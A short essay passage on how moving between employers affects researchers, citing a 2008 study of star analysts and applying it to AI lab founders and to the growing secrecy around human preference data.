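Who else moves also matters. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) studied star analysts at investment banks and found that those who changed employers did worse for at least five years. The decline was largest for analysts who went alone or to a weaker firm, and those who brought colleagues showed no significant drop. Amodei left with nearly a dozen people, several of whom had built GPT-3 together. Christiano began ARC as its only researcher and worked on a different kind of problem.

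These studies come from industries that kept most of their methods private or patented them. The preference researchers published their formulas, much of their code, many of their labels and their instructions to labellers, so a new employee had less to add. Since then the leading companies have become more secretive. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think mentions human preference data but doesn't give the number of comparisons. A competitor that wanted to know how Google collects them would now have more reason to hire someone who had done it.
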